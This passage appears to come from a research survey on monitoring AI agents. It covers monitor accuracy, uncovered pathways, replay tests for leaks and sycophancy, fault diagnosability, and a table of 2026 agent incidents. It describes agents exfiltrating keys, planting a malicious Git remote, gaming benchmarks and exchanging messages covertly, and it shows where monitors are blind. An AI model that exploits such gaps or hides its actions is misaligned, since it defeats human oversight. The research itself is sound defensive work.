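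Sun and colleagues also examined the failures of those three models and found that the necessary evidence had been visible every time. This partly reflects how they built the test, since reviewers had confirmed that the evidence appeared in each session before the objection. The finding shows that monitors overlook or misread recorded evidence, but not how often evidence is missing in practice.

False alarms are a problem here too. In a separate test with 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the first group and 88% of the second. That is a balanced accuracy of 51%, barely better than guessing. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 55%. Grouping the evidence raised Luna's score to 55%, Kimi K3's to 64% and GLM-5.3's to 69%.

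### Is 99% coverage inadequate?

McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that monitoring has a more basic weakness. A monitor may not cover all the routes, or "effect pathways", by which an agent can affect the world. For example, a filter may check outgoing emails for sensitive data while the agent sends the same data out in a web address that it opens with a browsing tool.

Suppose a monitor covers 99% of pathways. McCann treats this as a 1% chance that any single action goes unmonitored. If actions are independent, the chance that at least one of n actions does so is

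1 − 0.99ⁿ.

At 99% coverage, the chance of missing at least one action is 63% over 100 actions and 99.996% over 1,000, if misses are independent. Since agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions in a task, McCann concludes that 99% coverage is inadequate for them.

The arithmetic is right, but the share of pathways a monitor misses can differ from the share of actions it misses. If the monitor misses one of an agent's hundred possible pathways, the agent may never use that pathway, or may use it constantly.

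Actions are not independent either. An agent's task and tools largely determine which routes it takes, so unmonitored actions tend to cluster in certain tasks. Suppose one task in ten requires an uncovered tool, and one action in ten uses that tool in those tasks. The average chance per action is still 1%, but the chance of at least one unmonitored action is about 10% in a task of 100 actions and still about 10% in a task of 1,000, because the other nine tasks in ten never use the tool. Without independence, an average of 1% per action is compatible with any chance from 1% to 100% of at least one unmonitored action in 100.

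An unmonitored action is also usually harmless, and a harmful plan often takes several steps. The script that stole login keys broke two of AgentSpy's rules, one by opening the key and another by contacting an unapproved server, so a monitor that missed one step could still have caught the other. A longer chain of actions gives the monitor more chances to catch this kind of harm.

Dependence can also make things much worse than McCann's formula implies. An attacker who knows about a gap will use it on the first attempt, and so might an agent that is trying to avoid notice. AgentSpy caught every attack that the agent carried out in four categories and none in the fifth, so repeating the backdoor a hundred times would probably produce a hundred misses. An overseer therefore needs to know which routes aren't covered and who might have reason to use them, which an overall percentage doesn't show.

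McCann proposes building systems in which every effect must pass through a single checkpoint that can allow or refuse it. This would remove uncovered pathways, and recording at the operating-system boundary already partly achieves this for actions on one machine. But the checkpoint would still need a rule for each action it receives, and McCann accepts that such a system will faithfully enforce a bad policy. If that policy permits every change inside the work folder, the checkpoint will also allow the malicious Git remote.

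## When does hidden tool state make one transcript insufficient?

Even a checkpoint that sees every action can record only the request sent to a shared service and the reply, not what the service held when it answered, such as cached results, stored permissions and other customers' data. Whether the reply was safe can depend on this hidden tool state.

Suppose a customer, Alice, asks a shop's assistant which delivery address is on her account. The assistant looks it up through a service that handles many customers, and replies "14 Mill Lane". That may be Alice's address, or the service may have confused two entries in its cache and returned the address of another customer, Bob. The transcript is the same in both cases, so neither the assistant nor its overseer has reason to suspect a mistake. Alice would notice the wrong address if she read the reply, but an agent that immediately printed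 a shipping label would not.

Real services have had faults of this kind. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, reports that for nearly two weeks a language model hosted by the internet company Cloudflare could include pieces of other users' requests in its answers, without any error message. A wrong setting and a bug in open-source software caused the fault, which an outside security researcher reported. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) counts 155 affected responses. Tools built for agents have had similar bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes a flaw in a standard kit for building tool servers that could send one client's data to another when both used the same running server. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes a tool server bug that may have shown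 customers' data to other users for a month in 2025.

A single transcript can be enough to raise suspicion if a leaked fragment looks out of place. Detecting the leak is harder when the fragment looks just like the customer's own data.

### Noninterference and two-run properties

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what a service like Alice's should guarantee. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence with the commands of a group G deleted. Let out_u(w) be what user u sees after w. The group G does not interfere with u if

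out_u(w) = out_u(P_G(w)) for every w.

In the shop, noninterference means that Alice sees the same address whether or not Bob has ever used the service. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude secrets that someone works out from information they are allowed to see, so Alice might still learn something about Bob that way.

Noninterference differs from most rules for agents because its equation compares two executions. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule against writing to the network after reading a file. A single run in which the system does this proves a violation. Noninterference depends on what the system would have done in another run, so it is a property of a whole set of possible runs, called a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is 2-safety, or more simply a two-run property, if two finite runs are always enough to prove a violation. In Alice's case,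 the proof would be two runs with the same question and the same record for Alice, but different data for Bob and different replies.

One transcript can't prove a violation, because a service that ignores Bob's data could have produced the same reply. It can't prove compliance either, because a service that copies Bob's address would also reply "14 Mill Lane" if Bob lived there. *Local Allow, Global Deny* uses the same reasoning in its impossibility proof. A violation is a difference between two runs, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm can't flag any single run and therefore detects no violations.

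The same work tests this with a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but must not let its offers depend on why the user is busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the busy slot is a confidential interview and it offers slot 11. Both offers are harmless on their own. Nine language models judged the actions in each run separately, 30 times each. Eight, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, never flagged a problem, and the ninth did so in three trials. When given both runs together, eight models flagged the pair every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

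A more detailed record can sometimes replace the second run. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) points out that a single trace can settle such a question if it also records where each piece of data came from. A note that Alice's reply came from Bob's record would be enough. Recording sources would not help with the scheduling assistant, because it copies no private text into its message and only its choice of slot depends on the secret. A monitor of single runs could block every message sent after the assistant has read the reasons, but that would also stop nearly all the harmless ones.

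Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user already believes, also takes two runs to detect. If a user says that a claim is true and the assistant agrees, the assistant may have judged the claim on its merits or simply followed the user. The overseer can find out by asking again with the opposite opinion, since an honest assistant would give the same verdict both times. Even an overseer who knows the claim is false can tell from one run only that the assistant made a mistake, not whether it was ignorant or flattering the user.

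### Imagining a second run and executing one

The obvious remedy is to replay the request with one hidden condition changed and compare the results. For Alice, the overseer would change Bob's data and ask for her address again. Xu tested how much of the benefit comes from the second run and how much from telling the monitor how to use it. The comparison rule was to block the reply if the stated value differed between runs and approve it if the value was the same. The table gives the monitors' average balanced accuracy on leaks that are invisible in a single transcript.

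| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| One transcript and an executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the customer's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

The last row covers only six models, so small differences between it and the other rows may reflect the choice of models.

Imagining the second run adds no evidence, because the monitor must construct it from a transcript that is equally likely in both worlds. When the models repeated the value in the transcript, they approved almost every reply. When they imagined a different value, the rule required them to block, but they did so only 15% of the time. Xu suggests that they discounted a discrepancy they had invented. That is reasonable, and following the rule strictly would not have raised their accuracy above chance, because the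 imagined discrepancies were unrelated to the leaks.

An executed run differs because Bob's new data can change the reply. Without the rule, the models failed to use much of this evidence. One model scored 49% even when given the customer's true address. The rule raised scores by more than 20 points with a second run and by more than 30 with the stored value. The stored value works best, but an overseer who can reliably look up every correct answer has little need for replay.

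The remedy also worked on the real server code with the caching flaw. Xu left the flaw in place and changed only whose data was in the cache's shared slot. Balanced accuracy was 51.0% with one transcript, 63.5% with a second run, and 92.6% with both a second run and the rule.

Replay was less dependable for sycophancy. With a second run and the rule, the average was 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on leaks but at chance on sycophancy, and the rule lowered GPT-4o's score from 99% to 89%. Two of seven models also lost up to 39 points as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. These were older models, and the scheduling assistant results suggest that newer ones compare runs more reliably. An overseer would still need to test a monitor on the property and session length it will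 be used on.

### How many replays does randomness require?

Two runs are enough to show whether anything has leaked only if the service always gives the same reply to the same data. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so replies can differ even when nothing has leaked.

Xu's proof uses a service that answers yes or no. A safe service says yes half the time, whatever data Bob has. A leaky one says yes half the time with Bob's old data, but with probability ½ + ε after his data changes. Suppose the overseer replays the request k times under each condition. The total variation distance between everything the overseer sees from the safe service and everything it sees from the leaky one is then at most about ε√k. Putting this into the accuracy bound gives

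BA ≤ ½ + ½ε√k.

A balanced accuracy of 95% is possible only if ε√k is at least 0.9, so k must be at least 0.81/ε². That is about 80 replays per condition if the leak changes the chance of a yes by ten percentage points, and about 8,100 if it changes it by one. Comparing how often the service answers yes under each condition also takes on the order of 1/ε² replays, so a leak half as strong takes four times as many to detect. If both services can give either answer, no finite number of replays makes the overseer certain.

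Real replies can take far more than two values. If the overseer doesn't know how a safe service's replies normally vary, the number of replays needed also grows with the number of possible replies.

An overseer who controls the randomness can avoid much of this work. *CascadeLedger* (2026) describes an audit for systems that decide step by step whether to pay for another model's answer. The audit fixes the random seed and everything the system has legitimately seen, then changes one hidden item at a time. If the system's actions change before it is entitled to see that item, they must have depended on it, even if the log shows no access. But the overseer of a hosted service may not be able to set the seed, and small numerical differences on a busy server can change the wording even when the seed is fixed.

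### Watching one field or the whole reply

Most random variation is harmless rewording, so the overseer could ignore the wording and compare only the requested value, such as the address. Xu tested this by drawing the other customer's value from a pool of four in each run. A leak escapes notice only if every run draws the same value. The probability of this is 4^(1−k) for k runs, or 25% for two runs and 1.6% for four. Comparing only the requested value gave a balanced accuracy of 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four, close to the theoretical 87.5% and 99.2%.

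This approach can miss leaks of Bob's data somewhere else, perhaps in a passing remark about a recent order. In another test, monitors that compared only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but missed 98.6% of leaks in a second detail. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the second detail but also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions. GPT-4o's results fell between the two, catching 40% of leaks in the second detail and flagging 6% of clean sessions.

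A simple model shows why this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose a reply has m fields, and a leak is equally likely to affect any one of them. Each field also varies harmlessly between two runs with probability q, independently of the others. The monitor compares s of the fields across the two runs and flags the reply if any of them differs.

- A clean reply passes if none of the s fields varies, which has probability (1 − q)^s.
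- A leak escapes if it is in an unwatched field and none of the watched fields happens to vary, which has probability (1 − s/m)(1 − q)^s.

Averaging the share of leaks caught and the share of clean replies approved gives

BA = ½[1 − (1 − s/m)(1 − q)^s + (1 − q)^s] = ½ + ½ · (s/m) · (1 − q)^s.

Watching another field increases s/m but reduces (1 − q)^s. Setting the derivative of s(1 − q)^s to zero gives the best number of fields,

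s* = −1/ln(1 − q), or about 1/q when q is small.

At that point (1 − q)^s equals 1/e, so for small q the best balanced accuracy is about

½ + 1/(2eqm).

The best number of fields to watch doesn't depend on m, as long as the reply has at least that many. As replies get longer, the monitor watches a shrinking share of them, and its accuracy falls towards 50%. With 20 fields that each vary 10% of the time, the best choice is to watch nine or ten, which gives a balanced accuracy of only 58.7%. If each field varied 1% of the time, the monitor could watch all 20 and reach 90.9%. Reducing q, by comparing meanings instead of exact words, therefore helps much more than choosing the fields cleverly.

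The model is pessimistic in assuming that the monitor compares only one pair of runs and treats every difference alike. With more replays, the monitor could estimate how much each field normally varies and flag unusual changes, but the number of replays needed would again scale as 1/ε².

Choosing the wrong measure of difference can also produce a false positive. *Local Allow, Global Deny* audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling assistant and at first found a statistically significant leak. The raw outputs showed that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. The analysis program had been counting a word, so it picked up an incidental difference in phrasing. When the researchers compared the slots themselves, they found no leaks in 80 runs, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

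### Evidence spread over several transcripts

Sometimes the missing evidence is in another transcript, and the overseer only has to read the two together. In *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) pooled between 10 and 600 transcripts to find abuse spread over several of them and agents that gamed their tests. According to Xu, they argue from the theory of hyperproperties that judges of single transcripts provably miss such failures. Unlike replay, pooling doesn't let the overseer choose what changes between transcripts. Two customers' sessions usually differ in many ways, so a difference in the replies may have several explanations.

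In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system splits a secret into k parts, and anyone who has all the parts can reconstruct it. If each run reveals a different part, no single transcript contains the secret, and an overseer needs k transcripts to prove that the system has revealed it. If the rule against revealing secrets covers those split into any number of parts, no fixed number of transcripts is always enough to prove a violation.

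A problem found by pooling transcripts may also be visible in a single one. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) compared the actions of different models on the same tests and displayed those that were unusually common in one group. This led them to a coding benchmark in which agents could copy the original solution from the project's history. After the maintainers closed the loophole, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The copying had been visible in individual transcripts, but the researchers learned what to look for by comparing models. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action on another benchmark, it described the action as routine, but it recognised the problem after reading a report of the exploit.

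*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor pooling weak signs across accounts detected misuse about 30% earlier than one judging each transcript separately. This advantage narrowed as harmless background traffic grew.

Other failures build up over several steps of a single run, and a monitor can catch these just by keeping count. *Local Allow, Global Deny* also tested a calendar agent built on Qwen3-30B. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent made a series of disclosures that were individually permitted but together exceeded what the user had agreed to. With a guard that checked each action against the task, this still happened in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total disclosed prevented all of these failures and blocked none of the harmless runs.

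The steps may also fall in different sessions. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents in pairs of sessions where the harmful action is possible only in the second. In one pair, the agent can only read files in the first session but has permission to delete them in the second, so it can remove a project's documentation. A reviewer who looks only for harmful actions would find nothing in the first session.

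With several agents, an overseer may be able to detect a problem only by connecting their records. In Janssen's example, one agent is allowed to read confidential information about a business deal and another is allowed to message a trading desk. A breach occurs if information from the first agent reaches the desk through the second, and two lists of permitted actions don't show whether it did. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The records may also belong to different companies, and an overseer who has only one side of the exchange then needs the other company's cooperation to combine them.

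### When the hidden state cannot be reset

Clarkson and Schneider's theory assumes that an observer can reset the system at any time and start a new run. In practice, an overseer often can't. The shop can ask its service for Alice's address again, but if another company owns the service, the shop can't change Bob's data or restore the cache. By the time anyone investigates, the cache may have replaced the mixed-up entry. The second reply will then be correct, but it will be little help in working out what happened in the first.

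Replay can also be unsafe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses an agent whose transcript shows the same payment instruction twice. The payment tool may have run twice, or it may have run once and left two records. Sending the instruction again to check could make another payment. An overseer could use a test copy of the payment system, but the copy would have to contain the hidden state that caused the problem, and an overseer who already knew that state might not need the test.

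Even a successful replay shows only that the reply didn't depend on the changed data in those two runs. Xu notes that a system able to recognise a test might behave well only while somebody is testing it, so the reply could still depend on that data in other runs.

If replay during use is impossible, the overseer can still run paired tests on a copy beforehand, or accept false alarms from single transcripts and review them. *Local Allow, Global Deny* also suggests preventing the dependence by producing each message only from information the agent may use for it. For example, if a scheduling assistant receives the free times but never the reasons for the busy ones, those reasons can't affect its offers. This requires an extra run to produce the message, and the assistant loses any legitimate help from the reasons, such as knowing which meeting is easy to move.

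## Can harm that appears late still be detected in time?

An overseer who can't replay a request may still learn what happened by waiting. The lost backup leaves no sign in the transcript, but anyone who tries to restore the data will discover the loss. Waiting works only if something is bound to reveal the loss, and it is useful only if that happens while the overseer can still act.

### Faults that must eventually show

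Control engineers call a hidden fault diagnosable if it can't stay hidden for ever. After a bounded number of further steps, the records must differ from those of every fault-free run. Sampath and colleagues gave the standard definition in 1995. Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, restates it for systems that move between a finite number of states through a series of events, only some of which leave a record. Let s be a run that has just had a fault, and let st be the same run followed by further events t. The fault is diagnosable if for every such s there is a number n such that

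whenever t has at least n events, every possible run w with O(w) = O(st) also contains a fault.

Suppose the company tests its backup every seventh day by restoring it. Let Nᵢ be the state in which the backup exists and i days have passed since the last test, and let Fᵢ be the same state with the backup gone. The system is then a small automaton:

| State | What happens that day | Record | Next state |
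|---|---|---|---|
| Nᵢ (i < 6) | Nothing, or a harmless cleanup | "quiet" or "finished" | Nᵢ₊₁ |
| Nᵢ (i < 6) | The cleanup deletes the backup | "finished" | Fᵢ₊₁ |
| Fᵢ (i < 6) | Nothing, or another cleanup | "quiet" or "finished" | Fᵢ₊₁ |
| N₆ | Test | "passed" | N₀ |
| F₆ | Test | "failed" | Loss known |

After the first "finished", the overseer can't tell whether the system is in an N state or an F state. But the loss is still diagnosable, because a failed test follows any deletion within six days and no fault-free run contains a failed test.

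Now suppose the team may postpone the test. This adds a record, "postponed", which leads from N₆ to N₀ and from F₆ to F₀. The team can repeat this loop forever, and the records will be the same with and without the backup, so logging each postponement doesn't help. No n is large enough, so the loss is no longer diagnosable.

This is a worst-case definition. If the team postponed half its tests at random, it would almost certainly find the loss eventually, after an average of 10.5 days instead of 3.5, but it couldn't guarantee finding it by any particular date. A rule against postponing more than twice in a row would make the loss diagnosable again, within 20 days.

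Engineers can check for such loops automatically. The method Yin describes runs two copies of the automaton side by side, allowing only moves that keep their records identical, and looks for a loop in which one copy has had a fault and the other hasn't. An automaton with n states gives at most n² pairs of states to check, so the method is practical for fairly large models. But when several observers each see only part of the system, no algorithm can decide in general whether they could diagnose a fault by combining their separate verdicts, as Ritsuka and Rudie (2022) explain in *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems*.

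An overseer can also detect a fault without knowing when it happened. De Santis and Di Benedetto (2016), in *Observability and Diagnosability of Finite State Systems*, measure the delay before detection separately from the uncertainty about when the fault occurred. A failed weekly test proves that the backup disappeared after the last successful test, but if three scripts ran that week, it doesn't show which one to fix.

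### Predicting a fault, and records that arrive late

Ideally, the overseer would know before the backup disappears. In Yin's strict sense, a fault is predictable if an observer can always raise the alarm before it happens and never raises a false one. This requires that, at some point before the fault, the records rule out every future without it. The cleanup transcript doesn't meet this requirement, because the same command comes before both a harmless run and a harmful one. The overseer could predict the loss from the configuration file by reading the list of folders before the script runs, provided the script is certain to run.

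Weekly tests thus let an overseer diagnose the loss but not predict it. The standard for prediction is also stricter than an overseer usually needs. A file that made deletion likely but not certain would not meet that standard, but it would still be a good reason to stop the script.

Delayed readings can remove a guarantee that a fault will be detected in time. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an air heater. A sensor detects dust, the fan clogs unobserved, and another sensor then reports a high temperature. The clog must be diagnosed within three steps. The temperature reading always arrives in time if readings are at most two steps late. With delays of up to three steps, the overseer may have only the dust reading by the deadline, and a heater with a working fan could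 have produced that too.

In this example, one more step before the deadline would solve the problem. Lost records are worse than late ones because no amount of extra waiting is sure to be enough. If reports of both passed and failed backup tests can go missing, the overseer could wait forever without learning whether the backup works. If only reports of failed tests can go missing, a missing report on a test day shows that the test failed. An overseer should require a report of every test, including the successful ones, and order a new test when a report doesn't arrive.

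### In time for what?

Detection can come in time to prevent a harm, to limit it, or only to learn from it. In the case of the lost backup, an overseer can prevent the harm only until the script runs, and can limit it only until the database's disk fails.

When harm builds up steadily, a simple estimate of the damage is

damage ≈ L₀ + h · (D + R),

where L₀ is the harm done at once, h is the harm per unit of time, D is the detection delay and R is the time needed to respond. The faulty script at Kyoto University deleted about 1.8 terabytes an hour on average. At that rate, stopping it a day earlier would have saved about 43 terabytes.

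The daily harm from the lost backup is the risk of losing the database while no backup exists. Suppose the database's disk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day, and losing the database would cost $1 million. Each day without a backup then costs $1,000 on average. If backups are tested weekly, a deletion goes unnoticed for an average of 3.5 days, and making a new backup takes one more day, so the deletion costs about $4,500. With tests every 30 days, it costs about $16,000. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows how much earlier detection is worth.

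The estimate is too low if harm speeds up, for example because other systems copy a corrupted file. If the rate of harm grows in proportion to the time since the fault, doubling the delay quadruples the harm that accumulates. Faster detection barely reduces the harm if nearly all of it is in L₀.

### Three kinds of violation in a trading agent

The delay D depends on what the monitors can see. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies this in a mathematical model of AI agents that trade or manage money. The model describes an agent's condition by a few measures of risk, such as leverage (how much the agent has borrowed relative to its own funds). When the agent starts to misbehave, for example because somebody has fed it false prices, these measures drift in some direction v.

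Monitors have two channels. One shows what the agent attempts, such as an order it has drafted, before any control can block it. The other shows the resulting level of risk. Let H_a and H_x be matrices that describe what the monitors read from the attempts and from the risk levels, and let A describe how the risk measures affect one another over time. Every violation then belongs to one of three classes:

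- seen directly, if H_a v ≠ 0;
- seen only after a lag, if H_a v = 0 but H_x Aⁿ v ≠ 0 for some n = 0, 1, 2, …;
- never seen, if H_a v = 0 and H_x Aⁿ v = 0 for every n.

Suppose the monitors record the size of each drafted order but not whether the agent has hedged it by taking an offsetting position. An agent that stopped hedging would look normal until its overall risk rose. The signal from such a violation grows as tⁿ⁺¹, where t is the time since it began and n is the smallest value that satisfies the second condition, so the signal starts very weak when n is large. A control that automatically reduces risk can also hide the violation, because it holds down the level the monitors track.

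Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the class that is never seen with a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations without reading their targets. The count stays the same if the agent makes its changes to the live version of a program instead of a scratch copy. One monitor that read the targets would help, but more counters wouldn't. The classification assumes that misbehaviour changes only the drift of the risk measures. If it also made them more erratic, monitors might detect that instead.

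Even when monitors can detect a violation, adding more of them helps less if their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred monitors still has about half the error variance of a single monitor.

For violations seen directly, the average detection delay in the model is

D = Δ · (½ + ln(1/α)/I),

where Δ is the time between looks, α is the tolerated level of false alarms and I is the information gained per look. In a worked example, monitors look every 0.1 seconds, α is 0.001 and I is 0.2, so detection takes about 3.5 seconds. The response takes another 0.05. The agent's drift would break its leverage limit after 20 seconds, so the monitors have plenty of time. If they looked every 30 seconds, detection would take over 17 minutes. The slowest schedule that beats the drift on average is one look every 0.57 seconds.

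The numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee's simulations test their formulas, not whether real agents drift this way. Still, detection time can be compared with escape time in other systems too. A diagnosable fault is detected within a bounded delay, but that bound may be longer than the time available.

### Can monitoring stop an instant, irreversible act?

Some acts leave no time at all. Once a bank has executed a payment, an alarm one millisecond later can't call it back. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring during operation can't make such an event any less likely. If irreversible events arrive at an average rate Λ, the probability of at least one in a period T is

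1 − e^(−ΛT),

whatever the number of monitors, their speed or their power to intervene. Only removing the agent's ability to take the action reduces Λ.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that nothing the overseer does during operation changes either Λ or whether the agent is misbehaving. Nagaraj and Lee defend this by pointing out that a halt has to come before the event, while the controller learns of the event only when it happens. That is right for an event with no warning. Monitoring also made no difference in their simulation, but this result was almost guaranteed because they drew the time of the event independently of the monitoring.

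Many irreversible acts are preceded by warning signs. Suppose a hijacked agent behaves oddly before it sends a fraudulent payment, and the payment comes at a random moment, one minute later on average. A monitor that always needs 3.55 seconds to notice the odd behaviour and halt the agent would be too late in about 6% of cases and would prevent the other 94%, even though the payment is instantaneous and irreversible. An attacker who knew about the monitor would try to send the payment without the odd behaviour, and the impossibility result would then apply.

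Checking an action before it takes effect also works. A payment system can hold each order until a monitor has examined it, which leaves time between the agent's decision and the moment the payment becomes irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee accept that their result fails when such an interval exists, but they classify confirmation steps and settlement delays as prevention, not runtime control. Their result therefore shows only that no scheme can detect and then stop an event that gives no warning, and an overseer can often make the event take longer.

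The interval has to be long enough for evidence to arrive. Suppose the company's storage machine holds deleted files for a while before erasing them. With the weekly test and one day to respond, a seven-day hold always leaves enough time to recover the backup. A five-day hold works only if the test comes within four days of the deletion, which happens two thirds of the time if all six possible days are equally likely. If the team can postpone the test indefinitely, no fixed hold is sure to be long enough.

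### When only the agent foresees the harm

A check in advance is also of little use if the person checking can't see the danger, even though the agent sometimes can. In Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way and that the stack will probably fall. The operator on the floor can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%.

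The fast retrieval is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator therefore expects

0.7 · 430 − 0.3 · 840 = +49,

and would let the robot proceed. The robot can pause and ask for a decision, at a cost of 100. But if the operator doesn't treat the request as evidence of danger, the expected value is still +49 and the answer is still yes. The robot would pay 100 for nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

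The failure disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it knows of a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the retrieval is worth −840, and stops it. The robot is unsure whether this operator minds dropped goods at all, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator does is above 12%. If the robot asked before every retrieval, its requests would no longer serve as warnings, and the operator would again value each retrieval at +49 and approve them all.

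Without this understanding, the operator can still learn from accidents, but only after the harm is done. Something falls in 90% of retrievals from the damaged shelf and in none from a sound one. The other 10% of retrievals from the damaged shelf look normal at first but cause instability later.

Tong's model assumes that the robot and the operator want the same thing. An agent that cared more about speed would have a reason not to ask, and the operator would take its silence as a sign of safety. The agent also can't warn about a danger it hasn't noticed. The cleanup agent had no reason to open the configuration file, so it didn't know there was anything to warn about. A tool for looking ahead is not always enough. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a simulator to consult before acting. They often did worse with it, mostly because they asked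 it the wrong questions, misread the answers or didn't act on them consistently.

### Early proxies

An overseer who can't wait for the real outcome may look for an early sign of it. Checking each night that the backup file exists takes much less work than restoring it. Suppose this check catches 80% of losses after half a day on average, and the weekly test catches the other 20%, such as files that are present but unreadable. The average delay in detection falls from 3.5 days to 1.1, and the cost of a loss falls from $4,500 to about $2,100. But if the company dropped the weekly test because the nightly check seemed good enough, that 20% would go unnoticed until a disk failed.

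Medicine has long faced this problem because drug trials often measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure, in place of a later one, such as death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict death in such patients. But patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who didn't. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Once the surrogate is known, also knowing which treatment a patient received must not help predict the real outcome. The heart drugs failed this condition because they also affected survival in other ways.

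A proxy for harm by an AI system can fail in the same way. The existence of a backup file may predict a successful restore for years, until an agent starts compressing old files in a format that the restore program can't read. Past data can't rule this out, because the agent's action is new. The overseer has to keep checking the proxy against real outcomes, at least for a sample of cases, and recheck it whenever the agent changes.

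### Simulated hindsight

Another way to avoid waiting is to simulate the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that raters prefer. A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that prediction too optimistic. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what the user does and what follows before the rater judges the advice. The simulator predicts the outcome without access to the conversation, so the model can't get a better rating by making its advice sound more promising.

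They tested it on a shopping assistant that could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer could not. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price. Another language model played the customers and raters during training. The researchers then recruited 200 people to use assistants trained with each kind of feedback:

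| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row would not have shown any sign of the problem. This is good evidence that hindsight can correct ratings based on what merely looks good, although the models were small and the choices simple. The case was also easy to simulate, because a table of product features determined whether a purchase was suitable.

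Liang and colleagues argue that the method helps even when the simulator is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. This removes a reason for the assistant to mislead the user. However, a simulated outcome, like the imagined second runs in Xu's experiment, adds no evidence about what happened.

Simulation could still help in training. If the simulator correctly predicted that one in a thousand unread scripts destroys something important, the cleanup agent would sometimes lose reward for running them and might learn to read them first. This requires accurate probabilities, which current models have trouble producing. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests language models on simulated societies with known hidden states, found that the models were competent at extending trends but weak at predicting the effects of interventions.

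Further training can make an accurate simulator worse. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), a model predicted the probabilities of hazards from a robot's push to within 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons between pairs of predictions moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur in that situation, and the robot avoided safe pushes. Training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points.

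Real outcomes also contain information that no simulator had. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to forecast events whose outcomes are already known, hiding everything published after the forecast date. The model gets feedback from real outcomes without anyone having to wait for them. An overseer could do the same with old cleanup runs and the restore tests that followed, if someone ran those tests and kept the results.

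## Were the agent incidents of 2026 unobservable or unnoticed?

Several times in 2026, AI agents acted on real computer systems in ways their developers had not intended, and sometimes weeks or months passed before anyone responded. An overseer can miss a harm because nobody recorded the evidence, nobody read it, or somebody read it and misjudged it. Only missing evidence calls for a new observation channel, and in most of these cases the evidence existed.

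The overseer here is usually a company, and the employee who reads a record may not be the one who decides what to do about it. A company can therefore hold the evidence, employ someone who understands it, and still do nothing.

| Incident | Where the evidence was | First to notice | Time until then | Why the overseer missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's isolated agents exchange messages | Shared package cache, transcripts | An OpenAI team, late May | About 2 weeks | Staff saw it but didn't stop it |
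| The agents break into Hugging Face | Transcripts, package cache, Hugging Face's records | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About 2 days | OpenAI wasn't reading the transcripts |
| Agents share answers on a German wiki | The wiki's edit history | A volunteer moderator, 2 June | 9 days | The moderator took it for spam |
| Anthropic's "simulated" targets are real (three cases) | Stored transcripts | Anthropic, 24 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Nobody read the transcripts |
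| The same (fourth case) | Stored transcripts | Anthropic, August | 6 to 8 months | The first search skipped them |
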